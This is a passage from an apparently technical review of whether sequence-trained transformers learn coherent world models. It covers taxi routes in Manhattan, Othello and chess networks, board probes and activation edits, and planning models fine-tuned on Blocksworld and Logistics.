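Language models trained on ordinary text showed a similar gap between performance and consistency. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about who sits where in a row of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But it scored only 0.21 on compression, because it often accepted a further clue after one set of statements and rejected the same clue after an equivalent set.

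### The kind of data and the amount

The three Manhattan networks differ in more than the kind of route they learned from. The random-walk network was trained on about 30 times as many routes as the shortest-path network and has 17 times as many parameters, so comparing these two can't show which difference mattered.

The noisy-path network had the same architecture as the random-walk network and 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, but it did no better than the shortest-path network on compression, barely better on distinction, and worse under detours. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) points out that Vafa's team made five passes through the noisy paths and only one through the random walks, so the noisy-path network processed about 8.4 billion tokens in total and the random-walk network about 4.7 billion. Neither network size nor training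 length can explain why random walks worked better.

The random-walk dataset contains nearly three times as many distinct tokens as the noisy one, so one confound remains, dataset size. The team did not control for it by training a network on a random-walk dataset cut down to the size of the noisy one. Still, a 14-fold increase in near-optimal routes raised distinction recall only from 0.20 to 0.24, so a further threefold increase probably would not have raised it to 1.00 by itself.

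The shortest-path dataset, the smallest of the datasets, contains about 112 million turns, so it shows each street about 11,000 times on average. A learner that assumed streets stay in place regardless of the taxi's destination could have drawn most of the map from it, but the training objective doesn't require that assumption. In this experiment the state includes the destination, which gives about 21 million states. The shortest-path data visit each state about five times on average, and the taxi makes the same turn nearly every time because there is rarely more than one shortest path. The random walks visit each state about 210 times on average and try every legal turn. The shortest paths therefore cover the physical streets amply, but their state coverage is thin and their action coverage is close to the minimum. The coverage ratio is hard to use in practice because it depends on which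 states the learner treats as alike.

The tests may favour the random-walk network for two reasons. First, the team used random walks to generate the paired routes for the compression test, so the routes resemble that network's training data and not the others'. The team discarded routes with any turn to which the network gave less than 1% probability, which reduces the mismatch but does not remove it. Second, the threshold penalises a network trained on shortest paths for giving a tiny probability to a legal but wasteful turn, because the tests count this as a failure to represent the street.

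Neither problem explains the path-trained networks' poor results. With the threshold at one in a million, both networks reach a compression score of 0.70, but their distinction recall stays below 0.3, so they have mostly become less discriminating. The detour results do not depend on a threshold. For the random-walk network, however, the choice of threshold matters a good deal. At one in ten thousand, it scores 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall, much better than the headline figure of 0.50 suggests.

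### Losing one's place on a good map

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the random-walk network's map was incoherent, even though the network could tell all those states apart. They had it generate 6,400 routes and tried to draw the map that these routes implied. The result included streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from those was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network's mistakes were not just occasional slips.

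Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network's activations and found another explanation, which the control had not ruled out. The network represents the map accurately but sometimes represents its current location incorrectly. From the activations, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Probes for the next intersection, given the current one and a legal turn, were right 89% of the time, even at intersections the probes had not trained on. When the network represents the wrong location, it will make systematic mistakes, and its routes will imply streets that don't exist.

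Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, 94 of which failed. In every pair, including the failures, the network's activations placed both routes at the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept two 12-move routes fixed and only moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The distance left to travel can't affect whether two routes end at the same intersection, so the score must largely reflect the length and difficulty of the remaining trip. The test is also very strict. Thirty continuations of 50 turns involve 1,500 checks, so a network that failed one check in 2,000 at random would fail about half of all pairs.

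The random walks rarely cover the difficult trips. A walk's destination is wherever it stops, so training rides typically start only 9 moves from their goal, while the routes used to draw the map start a median of 32 moves away. Most of the trouble came when a taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its goal. Such states make up 0.1% of rides like those in training and 5.4% of the rides in the mapping test. The random walks cover the streets thoroughly, but this gap in their coverage of the state space is easy to overlook because it has nothing to do with geography.

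In the two path-trained networks, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% and 17% of intersections by the same method, and their probes for the next intersection were right 24% and 12% of the time. However, both networks had learned the compass direction of the destination and used it to choose turns. Heading roughly towards the goal by the usual turns is an example of a shortcut policy. The shortest-path network does contain some information about its position, since a different kind of probe located it correctly 92% of the time, but this information is in a form that the network apparently makes little use of.

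Training for longer on the same walks makes a network more reliable. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller networks for six passes over the random-walk data. With ordinary next-move training, they report a compression score of 0.65 and say that 85% of routes were valid at a detour rate of 75%. Changing the training objective raised both figures further. But when Beckmann and colleagues scored the same next-move network with Vafa's original code, compression was 0.52, the same as for the original network. Success under the harsher kind of detour rose from 63% to 78%. With coverage unchanged, extra training seems to have helped the network keep track of its position, but the apparent gain in compression depends on how one computes the score.

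### Champions and random players in Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing disks on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disk must trap at least one line of opposing disks, which then change colour. One move can flip disks in many parts of the board, so a network needs to track the effects of earlier moves to identify the legal squares.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 80% of a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. When tested on unseen games of the kind each was trained on, the championship network proposed an illegal move 5.17% of the time and the synthetic network 0.01% of the time.

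To check that the synthetic network had not memorised games, the researchers trained another on 20 million games that never began with one of the four possible opening moves. It erred only 0.02% of the time. They note that different openings can lead to the same board, so this result rules out memorised sequences but not familiarity with the positions. When they edited the board information inside a network, its moves changed to match the edited board.

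When Vafa and colleagues retested the two original networks, the gap turned out to be much wider than the illegal-move rates suggest:

| | Championship games | Synthetic games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Valid games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Valid games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

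The network trained on championship games played complete legal games when none of its moves were changed, but when one move in ten was replaced with another legal move, almost none of its games stayed legal to the end.

There were almost 180 times as many synthetic games as championship games, so the randomness of the synthetic games may not be why the network trained on them did better. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship network did poorly simply because it had too few games, so he turned to chess, where human games are plentiful.

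Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, provide some support for this suspicion. They trained seven kinds of language model from scratch on either championship or synthetic games. With 20,000 games of either kind, GPT-2 made illegal moves 17.7% of the time after championship training and 26.8% after synthetic training, and the other six models also made fewer illegal moves after championship training. Training on the full championship set, which has well under 150,000 games, reduced GPT-2's error to 5.6%, while training on two million synthetic games reduced it only to 10.4%.

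But Yuan and Søgaard tested each network on the same kind of game it was trained on. Champions' games cover a small and fairly predictable part of what the rules allow, so a network can avoid illegal moves in them by imitating champions. The matched comparison therefore shows that much of the original gap in illegal-move rates came from dataset size, but not what the compression, distinction and detour results would be at equal sizes.

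### Chess against an adversary

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks with the same architecture on chess games, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random games. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the engine Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

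They call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample is enough to show that a model is unsound, so they use an adversary to search for one. The adversary plays White, makes only legal moves, and wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. This method avoids the probability thresholds used in the earlier tests.

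The strongest adversary picks the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to some illegal reply. A much weaker one moves at random. Balogh and Jelasity ran each adversary 1,000 times against every model, starting from ten-move openings taken from that model's training data.

No model was sound. The network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-move prediction made legal moves 99.86% of the time in unseen games, yet the strongest adversary defeated it in 97% of attempts. Balogh and Jelasity got similar results when they repeated the study with 24 networks that used LLaMA, a newer architecture.

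More data helped throughout. With next-move training, the random mover's success rate fell from 0.954 for 500,000 random games to 0.854 for 2 million and 0.673 for 10 million. But many models broke down abruptly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. Apart from draw rules, the length of a game doesn't affect which moves are legal, so these networks had wrongly learned to depend on game length.

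### Board probes and the choice of moves

Each chess network came with a linear probe that decoded the contents of all 64 squares from its last layer. For the networks trained on the largest random and human datasets, the probes correctly identified the contents of 96% and 97% of squares, respectively. If the networks used this representation of the board to choose moves, corrupting it should lead them to make illegal moves.

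Balogh and Jelasity tried this with an adversary that picks the move after which the probe's board is most wrong. It confused the probe but was poor at making the network err, and was sometimes less effective than an opponent that played the moves the network ranked highest. Against the network trained on human games, it won only about 6% of the time. When it did force an illegal move, the move was usually also illegal on the board that the probe reported. For the network trained on 10 million random games, only 14% of these moves were legal on that board.

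Improving the probe did not help either. Balogh and Jelasity trained the probe and the move prediction together in half of the networks. On the largest datasets, these probes were practically perfect, but the random mover still won 70% of its games against the random-games network, compared with 67% without joint training. The gradients of the two tasks, which show how each task would change the last layer, were almost at right angles, as one would expect if the tasks relied on separate parts of that layer.

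So a network can represent the board accurately without that representation having much effect on its choice of move. The networks may still use a board representation in earlier layers, since Balogh and Jelasity read only the last layer, where a network may have already turned the board position into a move. In the Manhattan network, position was easiest to read at layer 18 of 48, and the Othello edits that changed a network's moves began in the middle layers.

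### Do random games teach the rules better?

The Manhattan and Othello results suggest that networks learn the rules better from random data than from expert data. At first sight, the chess results suggest the opposite. With next-move training, the random mover defeated the network trained on 10 million random games 67.3% of the time and the one trained on 16 million human games 10.7% of the time. The strongest adversary defeated them 97% and about 39% of the time, respectively.

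Dataset size is a poor explanation. Random games are longer, so the two datasets differ by less than a fifth in number of moves (0.97 billion and 1.14 billion). The Stockfish dataset is smaller still, at 0.64 billion moves, yet the random mover beat the network trained on it only 14.9% of the time.

The length of the games under attack matters more. A network trained on human games presumably checkmates a random opponent quickly. Its games against the random mover lasted about 50 moves on average, while those of the random-games network lasted about 107, which left it far more chances to fail and brought more of its games near the 150-move limit. Balogh and Jelasity also report how many attacks succeeded through an illegal move, as opposed to a false declaration that the game was over. Dividing that share by the average length of the games gives a rough rate of illegal moves:

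| Training data | Training target | Random mover succeeds | Succeeds through an illegal move | Average length in moves | Illegal moves per 1,000 moves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500,000 random games | next move | 0.954 | 0.609 | 79 | 7.7 |
| 500,000 high-quality games | next move | 0.823 | 0.724 | 65 | 11.1 |
| 10 million random games | next move | 0.673 | 0.093 | 107 | 0.9 |
| 16 million human games | next move | 0.107 | 0.049 | 50 | 1.0 |
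| 10 million random games | all legal moves | 0.874 | 0.062 | 131 | 0.5 |
| 16 million human games | all legal moves | 0.914 | 0.151 | 132 | 1.1 |

Human games no longer have an advantage on this measure. The two large next-move networks made illegal moves at about the same rate, and at 500,000 games random data gave better results. These rates are rough, since illegal moves and false endings together account for well under half of the failures in some rows. Failures beyond move 150 may explain much of the rest.

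The networks in the last two rows learned to spread their probability evenly over all the legal moves at each step, rather than to predict the move somebody played. This objective gives both networks information that game records lack, which is whether an absent move was illegal or just bad. This is probably the fairest comparison in the study, and it favours random data, since the network trained on random games made illegal moves less than half as often as the other and its games were just as long.

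The starting positions also differed, because each network began from openings in its own training data. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the human-games network seemed sound mainly because it kept to familiar paths. It had learned to concentrate its probability on a few good moves, and in familiar positions good moves are legal. They therefore started it from random openings instead:

| Opening | Random mover succeeds | Strongest adversary succeeds |
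| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, 10 moves | 0.107 | about 0.39 |
| Random, 20 moves | 0.244 | 0.667 |
| Random, 40 moves | 0.360 | 0.785 |
| Random, 60 moves | 0.495 | 0.864 |

The network failed more often the further the opening took it from human play, although the rules did not change. This is strong evidence that it had not learned general rules of movement. It is not evidence that the random-games network had learned them better, because that network's failure rate was higher than any in this table, even though it started from positions like those it was trained on. Balogh and Jelasity did not test the random-games network from human openings.

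The method of choosing moves also makes the network trained on human games look better than it is. In the main experiment, each network played its most probable move, so only that move had to be legal. When Balogh and Jelasity let the networks sample from their four most probable moves at each step, the random mover's success rate against the human-games network more than doubled, to 0.246, while against the random-games network it rose only from 0.673 to 0.703. The predictions of networks trained on random games also matched the full set of legal moves in each position more closely.

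The chess study therefore narrows the claim about random data but does not overturn it. Networks trained on random games seem to learn more about what is possible in a position, including moves that no sensible player would make. But a network trained on a large collection of good games can break the rules less often per game, at least while play resembles those games. A developer who tested the human-games network only from ordinary openings would have good reason to prefer it, but no warning of how much less reliable it becomes when an opponent plays strangely.

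## Experiments with language models fine-tuned to plan

The chess and street-map networks learned everything from their training sequences. Most language-model agents start from a model already trained on much of the internet. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples. Such a model may have learned the rules of a puzzle before fine-tuning, so the choice of plans in the fine-tuning data might matter less.

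### Preconditions and effects

Researchers often test this on Blocksworld, the block-stacking puzzle, and on Logistics, in which vehicles carry packages between places. STRIPS, a standard notation for such puzzles, describes a state as the set of facts that are true in it. Every action a has preconditions pre(a), which must all be true beforehand, and effects, which consist of the facts add(a) that it makes true and the facts del(a) that it makes false. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, write the transition function as

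s′ = (s ∪ add(a)) \ del(a), provided that pre(a) ⊆ s.

Blocksworld has four types of action:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pick up x | x is on the table and clear, hand is empty | holding x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty |
| put down x | holding x | x is on the table, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x |
| stack x on y | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear |
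| unstack x from y | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty | holding x, y is clear | x is on y, x is clear, hand is empty |

With n blocks, this gives 2n² different actions, or 50 for five blocks, of which only a few are valid at any moment.

An agent can know an action's preconditions without knowing its effects, as the folder agent might with the deletion of tmp_budget.

### One model, three sets of plans

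Emami and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, on both puzzles. Their Blocksworld problems had three to five blocks, and their simplified Logistics had a single aeroplane and three or four packages. Each training example listed a goal, a starting state and a sequence of valid actions. For each puzzle they compared three sources of plans:

- optimal plans, which they computed with a classical planning program;
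- plain random walks, with the state where the walk stopped recorded as the goal;
- random walks without repeats, which never return to a state they have already visited.

The datasets were cut to the same number of plans within each domain, about 21,900 for Blocksworld and 16,200 for Logistics, and each version was trained three times with different random seeds.

They then tested the models on 166 unseen problems of familiar size. They also ran the ranking test, cutting each plan at a random step. A model passes the test for a plan only if it ranks every valid action above every invalid one.

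| | Plain random walks | Walks without repeats | Optimal plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld, goals reached | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Logistics, goals reached | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Blocksworld, ranking test passed | 80% | 36% | 9% |
| Logistics, ranking test passed | 82% | 33% | 4% |

On familiar problems the models plan almost equally well but rank actions very differently. Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in their Manhattan networks. The models trained on optimal plans put nearly all their probability on the action they choose, so the order of the other actions, valid and invalid, is close to arbitrary.

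### Why state coverage does not explain the gap

Emami and colleagues credit state coverage, but their own Blocksworld counts make this hard to accept as an explanation of the ranking results.

Three blocks can be in 22 different states, four blocks in 125 and five blocks in 866, for a total of 1,013, including the states where the hand holds a block. Before the team cut the datasets down, the plain walks and the walks without repeats each had exactly 1,013 distinct goals, so both kinds of walk had ended in every possible state. The reduced datasets still had about 22 plans per state on average, so not many states can have dropped out. State coverage was therefore practically complete in both datasets, yet training on one led to a score of 80% and training on the other to 36%.

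The two datasets differ in which actions they show in each state. Walks without repeats leave out any move that undoes the previous one, such as putting down a block just picked up, although such a move is always valid in Blocksworld. A model that imitated these walks perfectly would give the undoing move a probability of zero, the same as an impossible move, and would fail the ranking test.

A perfect imitator of the training data could pass only when the test cuts the plan before its first action, because then there is nothing to undo. A plan of N steps has N possible cut points, and only one is at the start. Emami and colleagues give the length of their walks as 2 to 5 steps in one place and 2 to 11 in another. If the test plans have the same lengths, a perfect imitator would pass about 32% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. The actual scores, 36% and 33%, are not far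 above these rates. The match is only rough, but it suggests that the low scores mostly reflect faithful imitation of data that leaves out some actions. Emami and colleagues also suggest that forbidding some valid actions may explain the gap.

Optimal plans leave larger gaps in the training data. Suppose three blocks are on the table and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan starts by picking up B. Picking up A or C is also possible, but a training set of optimal plans never includes either as the first move for this start and goal.

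One could count the goal as part of the state, as with the destination in Manhattan. Coverage would then be far from complete, because 21,851 plans can begin from at most 3% of the 765,052 possible pairs of a starting state and a different goal. But the walks without repeats did much worse in the ranking test than the plain walks, even though they should cover more of these pairs because they don't revisit states.

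### Distinct goals and plan length

The comparison with optimal plans is harder to interpret because those plans also had fewer distinct goals. In Blocksworld, they had 500, about half as many as the walks. In Logistics, they had 320, compared with about 3,000 for the walks. The number of goals cannot explain the gap between the two kinds of walk, but it may explain some of the gap between the walks and the optimal plans.

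Plan length may also explain some of the difference. Equal numbers of plans can contain different numbers of actions, and solving a five-block problem can take up to 16 steps, while the walks stopped after 5 or 11. Optimal plans also never contain a move that undoes the previous one. The longer these plans are, the fewer of the test's cut points fall at the start, and that alone would lower a perfect imitator's score. A cleaner experiment would match the number of actions, the distinct goals and the distances between start and goal, and vary only which valid actions appear in the data.

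### More blocks than in training

Emami and colleagues also gave the Blocksworld models problems with six to ten blocks. The rules are the same for any number of blocks, so a model that uses them to plan should be able to handle a sixth. The table shows the share of plans that reached the goal, with the standard deviation over the three seeds, and the share that contained only valid actions.

| Blocks | Goal reached: plain walks | Goal reached: no repeats | Goal reached: optimal | All actions valid: plain walks | All actions valid: no repeats | All actions valid: optimal |
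| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0% | 53% ± 5 | 59% ± 27 | 72% | 53% | 64% |
| 7 | 0% | 28% ± 4 | 31% ± 17 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 8 | 0% | 6% ± 6 | 14% ± 14 | 55% | 14% | 23% |
| 9 | 0% | 2% ± 3 | 6% ± 5 | 51% | 16% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 6% ± 6 | 58% | 4% | 10% |

The models with by far the best rankings on familiar problems never reached a goal on larger problems. Their rankings also became unreliable, and their probabilities no longer separated valid from invalid actions. So the 80% score was not evidence that they had learned rules that carry over to larger problems.

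This is probably because a plain walk keeps doubling back and tends to end only a few moves from where it began, so a model trained on such walks may have learned to write short plans. This would also explain why its plans contained only valid actions more often than the other models' plans did, since a short plan has fewer actions that could be invalid. The share of valid plans is therefore a poor measure of how well a model knows the rules.

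The models trained on optimal plans had the highest average success, but results varied so much between seeds that their lead over the models trained on walks without repeats means little. The models trained on walks without repeats gave more consistent results, and their rankings hardly changed on larger problems, which is the best evidence in the study for the team's conclusion. Still, the models trained on optimal plans were at least as good at reaching goals, even though their training data contained half as many distinct goals, which is hard to reconcile with the view that state coverage is the deciding factor.

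### What the probes could read

The study's linear probes gave different results from its rankings. For all three datasets, the probes distinguished valid from invalid actions almost perfectly from the middle layers onwards. They remained accurate on problems with six to ten blocks, even for the plain-walk models whose outputs had collapsed.

These probes concern preconditions. A second set was meant to read the facts that would hold after the appended action, which is closer to reading its effects. On the models trained on plain walks, these probes read perfectly whether the hand was empty, but they did not reliably read which block was on which. In Logistics, they were worst at reading where a package was.

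Emami and colleagues suspect that the probes struggled because some facts are rarely true. With five blocks there are 20 possible facts of the form "x is on y", and at most four can be true at once. The first set of probes gives some support for this explanation. Unstacking x from y is valid only if x is on y, so activations that reveal whether the move is valid must contain some information about which block is on which. But the evidence that these models represent which actions are valid remains much stronger than the evidence that they represent what an action does. The team analysed only valid plans and did not test whether the models use this information when they plan.

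The team also trained versions that wrote out the complete state after every action. This forces a model to predict effects but did not reliably improve the rankings. In Blocksworld, the score for optimal plans rose from 9% to 19%, while the score for walks without repeats fell from 36% to 20%. In Logistics, the models trained on walks now reached only 5% and 2% of goals, even though 97% of the plain-walk models' plans were valid. Emami and colleagues blame the much longer training sequences. When they added more walks, average success for the versions that wrote out states rose to 97%.

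### Ten puzzles and then an eleventh

Training on several puzzles covers more environments. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on plans from a dataset of 40,000 problems in ten planning domains. The model produced valid plans for 82.9% of new problems in those domains, but for none of 500 problems in two unfamiliar domains.

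The prompt contained the full rules of each domain, including the preconditions and effects of every action, so the model only had to apply them. It also succeeded far less often when the researchers gave the actions and objects arbitrary names that changed from one problem to the next, or when they merely removed timestamps and brackets from the plans.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning. The model generated several plans for each problem, and a checking program rewarded those that reached the goal and penalised those that broke a precondition. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to help. It argues that fine-tuning on plans can teach a model which steps tend to occur together, while reinforcement learning achieves correct planning mainly through exploration. In the experiment, reinforcement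 learning reached the same level in the familiar domains with half as many passes over the data, but success in the unfamiliar ones stayed at zero. Exploration improves action coverage, but here the model explored only the same ten domains.

Larger models show less of this weakness. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, without fine-tuning, the rules of eight domains and 360 new problems to solve. It solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234. With every name replaced by a random string, Gemini still solved 231. In its written reasoning it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so it may have relied on what it had read about them. But in the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names.

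So a language model can apply preconditions and effects it has only read about. The comparison can't show that the variety of Gemini's training data made the difference, because Gemini is also a far more capable model and may write tens of thousands of words of reasoning before it answers. It does show that the small fine-tuned model's failure on an eleventh puzzle is not a limit of language models in general.

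### Labelled failures and a different kind of attention

Núñez-Molina and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on sequences of actions in five planning domains. At each step of a training sequence, they picked a valid or an invalid action with equal probability and labelled it accordingly. These data are much more informative than Emami's, which contained only valid actions.

Their most successful network replaces the usual attention mechanism, by which a transformer draws on earlier parts of a sequence. In stick-breaking attention, step i gives an earlier step j the weight

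S(i, j) · Π_{j<k<i} (1 − S(i, k)),

where S(i, j) scores how relevant step j is. If a more recent step k has a score near 1, almost no weight is left for anything before it. This suits planning puzzles because only the last action that affected a fact determines whether it is true now. To know whether block B is clear, the network needs to find the last time something was stacked on B or taken off it.

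The team trained on sequences of up to 50 actions and tested on sequences of up to 200. With eight blocks, the stick-breaking network classified every action correctly in 99.8% of the longer sequences. Two standard transformers, which had been almost perfect on their training data, did so in 24% and 36%.

The researchers also extracted explicit rules from the networks. The training sequences ended with questions about which facts were true. After training, the team queried the network with the same questions at every step to reconstruct the states. They then derived each action's preconditions and effects from what was usually true before it and what usually changed. They gave these rules to an ordinary planning program, which solved every eight-block problem with the rules from the stick-breaking network.

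Rules extracted from the standard transformers also solved every problem when the team used short sequences for the extraction, and none when they used long ones. These networks had apparently learned the effects of actions but lost track of the state in sequences of unfamiliar length, much as the chess networks broke down after 150 moves. The extraction may make the networks look more accurate than they are, because it takes a majority vote over many steps, which removes occasional errors. The researchers also told the networks which facts to track. Without the questions at the end, the stick-breaking network's accuracy on long sequences fell from 98.5% to 87.1% in one set-up with 100 fixed starting states.

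In the dataset-size experiments, such a network needed to see only a small share of the states. With eight blocks and 1,000 training sequences, the best of three runs produced rules that solved every planning problem. An average sequence has about 25 puzzle actions, half of which are invalid and change nothing, so the data could include at most about 13,500 of the 695,417 states, or 2%. Action coverage was much better, since 25,000 attempts are enough to try each of the 128 actions nearly 200 times. An action changes the same few facts wherever the other blocks are, so a learner that recognizes this does not need to see most of the states. Classifying long sequences without a single error took more data. The network needed 5,000 training sequences to exceed 90% and 100,000 to reach 99.9%.

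Núñez-Molina and colleagues built the STRIPS rules into a network's structure, with a separate attention head for each fact and adjustable numbers that represent whether an action requires, changes or deletes that fact. The network did poorly with fewer than 50,000 sequences, although one might expect this structure to reduce the data it needs. It often failed to fit even the data it trained on. The researchers suspect that training gets stuck in bad solutions more easily when the dataset is small. So an architecture that can represent the rules exactly may still be harder to train than one that must learn how to represent them.

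### Writing out the computation

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on 1,000 Blocksworld plans solved 16.4% of new problems. In *Planning with Transformers*, Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) changed what the network has to do at each step and got close to 100% with only 25 million parameters.

The network writes a plan one move at a time. At each step, it reads an instruction containing the current tower and the goal, then writes the next move, the resulting tower and a pointer to the next instruction. A program stores this output and gives the network only the next instruction. In one example, the network takes 12 steps to unstack a tower of six blocks from the top and build the goal tower from the bottom.

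With 100 training problems for each number of blocks from 5 to 40, the network solved every test problem in the sizes reported. With 30 problems per size, it solved all test problems up to 35 blocks and 92% at 40 blocks. With five per size, success fell from 94% at six blocks to zero at 40. The method uses more data than the figure of 100 suggests. There are 36 sizes, which makes 3,600 problems, and each problem with n blocks yields 2n training steps, so the network learned from about 162,000 worked steps.

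40 blocks can form more than 10⁴⁷ different towers, so the training data covers a negligible fraction of the possible states. The network succeeds because each step is simple, either removing the last block from one list or copying the next block from another.

Action coverage is equally limited, because the training data show only the move that the procedure prescribes. The network writes down the correct result of that move, but its training data never show what would happen if the hand put a block somewhere else. It also fails if a problem includes a block number that was not in the training data, or more blocks than the training problems had. A network can therefore plan almost perfectly with a world model that covers only one action per state. A developer who wanted the network to compare alternative moves would need different training data.

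Results on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which disks move between three pegs, depended heavily on the format. When Futuhi and Sturtevant withheld 5% of the training steps, the network solved 92% of puzzles with up to 15 disks, but it solved only 41% when they withheld half. Most failures came from arithmetic on the pointers. When a separate program did the arithmetic, the network solved 100% of the puzzles, and the number of training steps needed grew only linearly with the number of disks, although the length of the solutions grows exponentially. When they replaced the pointers with a simple stack of instructions, the network solved every puzzle with up to 20 disks, even though 15% of the distinct steps were missing from its training data.

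In a further experiment, the network did learn about alternatives. Futuhi and Sturtevant trained it to run a depth-first search, which explores one path through a maze until it hits a dead end and then backs up. At each position, the network had to write out every valid move the search should explore next and the maze that would result. It completed all but one of 450 searches in unseen mazes. However, all the training mazes had exactly one route between any two points, and the network failed on open maps, where routes can meet again. Futuhi and Sturtevant attribute this failure both to their search, which keeps no record of visited positions and so can loop, and to the network not having learned a general enough model of how maps work.

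## Evidence from inside the networks

Probes of the chess networks and the fine-tuned planners found information that the networks' outputs did not fully reflect. Changing a network's activations can show whether it uses the information it encodes.

### Editing the board in an Othello network

In their Othello study, Li and colleagues trained a probe to read all 64 squares from the activations of the network they had trained on random games. The best probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for a probe on an untrained network. They then edited the board as follows:

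1. Take an unfinished game and choose one square to change, say E6 from white to black.
2. From the fourth layer on, adjust the activations x until the probe reads the changed board. Each small step is x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the changed board and α sets the step size.
3. Let the next layer compute its result and adjust that too, because later layers partly restore the original board.
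4. Compare the network's highest-ranked moves with the moves that are legal on the changed board.

If N moves are legal on the changed board, the error count is the number of illegal moves in the network's top N plus the number of legal moves missing from those N. Over 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means at least 94% of the edits produced exactly the right set of moves.

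Another 1,000 edits created boards that no legal game can produce. For these edits, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so at least 97% of them worked perfectly. No training game can have contained these boards, so the network can use its board representation outside the states it trained on.

Li's team used a probe with a hidden layer because their linear probes misread at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes made these errors because the network encodes whether a disk belongs to the player about to move, rather than its color. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. They could then edit a square with one addition per layer, x ← x + αd, where d is the probe's direction for the desired label. These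 edits reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10.

These edits show that the network encodes the current state and uses it to choose moves. They provide less evidence about whether it represents what moves do. A move in Othello is legal only if it flips at least one disk, so the network must distinguish which moves would flip a disk, but it need not work out the whole resulting board. Nanda and colleagues did find that the network encodes which disks the latest move flipped. When they removed this information for one disk, the network's moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disk had not flipped, and the average error fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit controlled the network's moves less well than editing the encoded board directly, but it bears on whether the network represents the effect of an action.

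### Many local rules

An eight-layer network cannot update the board one move at a time through a game of 60 moves. Researchers who traced individual neurons in 2024 suggested that it instead combines many local rules. One rule is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. This rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, but other rules may correct it in later layers. Other neurons each detect a few small arrangements of disks that make a particular move legal. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more general procedure.

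Nanda and colleagues had already found signs of something similar. From about the middle of the game, the network often represented the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it can't have derived those moves from the complete board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its moves late in the game, which suggests that several mechanisms operate together.

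The successful edits don't refute the local-rules account, because even an impossible board consists mostly of familiar small arrangements, and rules about those arrangements would still give the right moves. The account also doesn't show that the network lacks a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues, who require only accurate predictions. But it does make coverage more important, because a network with separate rules needs examples for each part of the board, while a network with one general rule for flipping disks could learn it in one part and apply it everywhere.

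Most of this evidence comes from one small network. Yuan and Søgaard compared several of their Othello models by fitting a linear map from one model's activations to another's. With maps fitted on matched positions, similarity scores ranged from 69% to 93%, which they consider stronger evidence that language models learn the board. The models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games each. On random games, GPT-2 and BART had a similarity of 93%, although both made illegal moves more than a quarter of the time. Two models can evidently resemble each other without either representing the board well, and the study included no interventions to test whether these models did.

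The two-move test is more informative because the second move is legal only if it fits the board produced by the first. Models trained from scratch on the full set of random games had error rates below 0.1% when predicting one move, but 2.8% to 5.5% when generating two. For models trained on championship games, the error rate rose from about 4–6% to 22–28%.

### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once, with 20 million random games of each. One pair of games was standard Othello and a variant in which a move flips only the two outermost disks of a trapped line. Both games have the same starting board and the same test for a legal move, so they differ only in what a move does.

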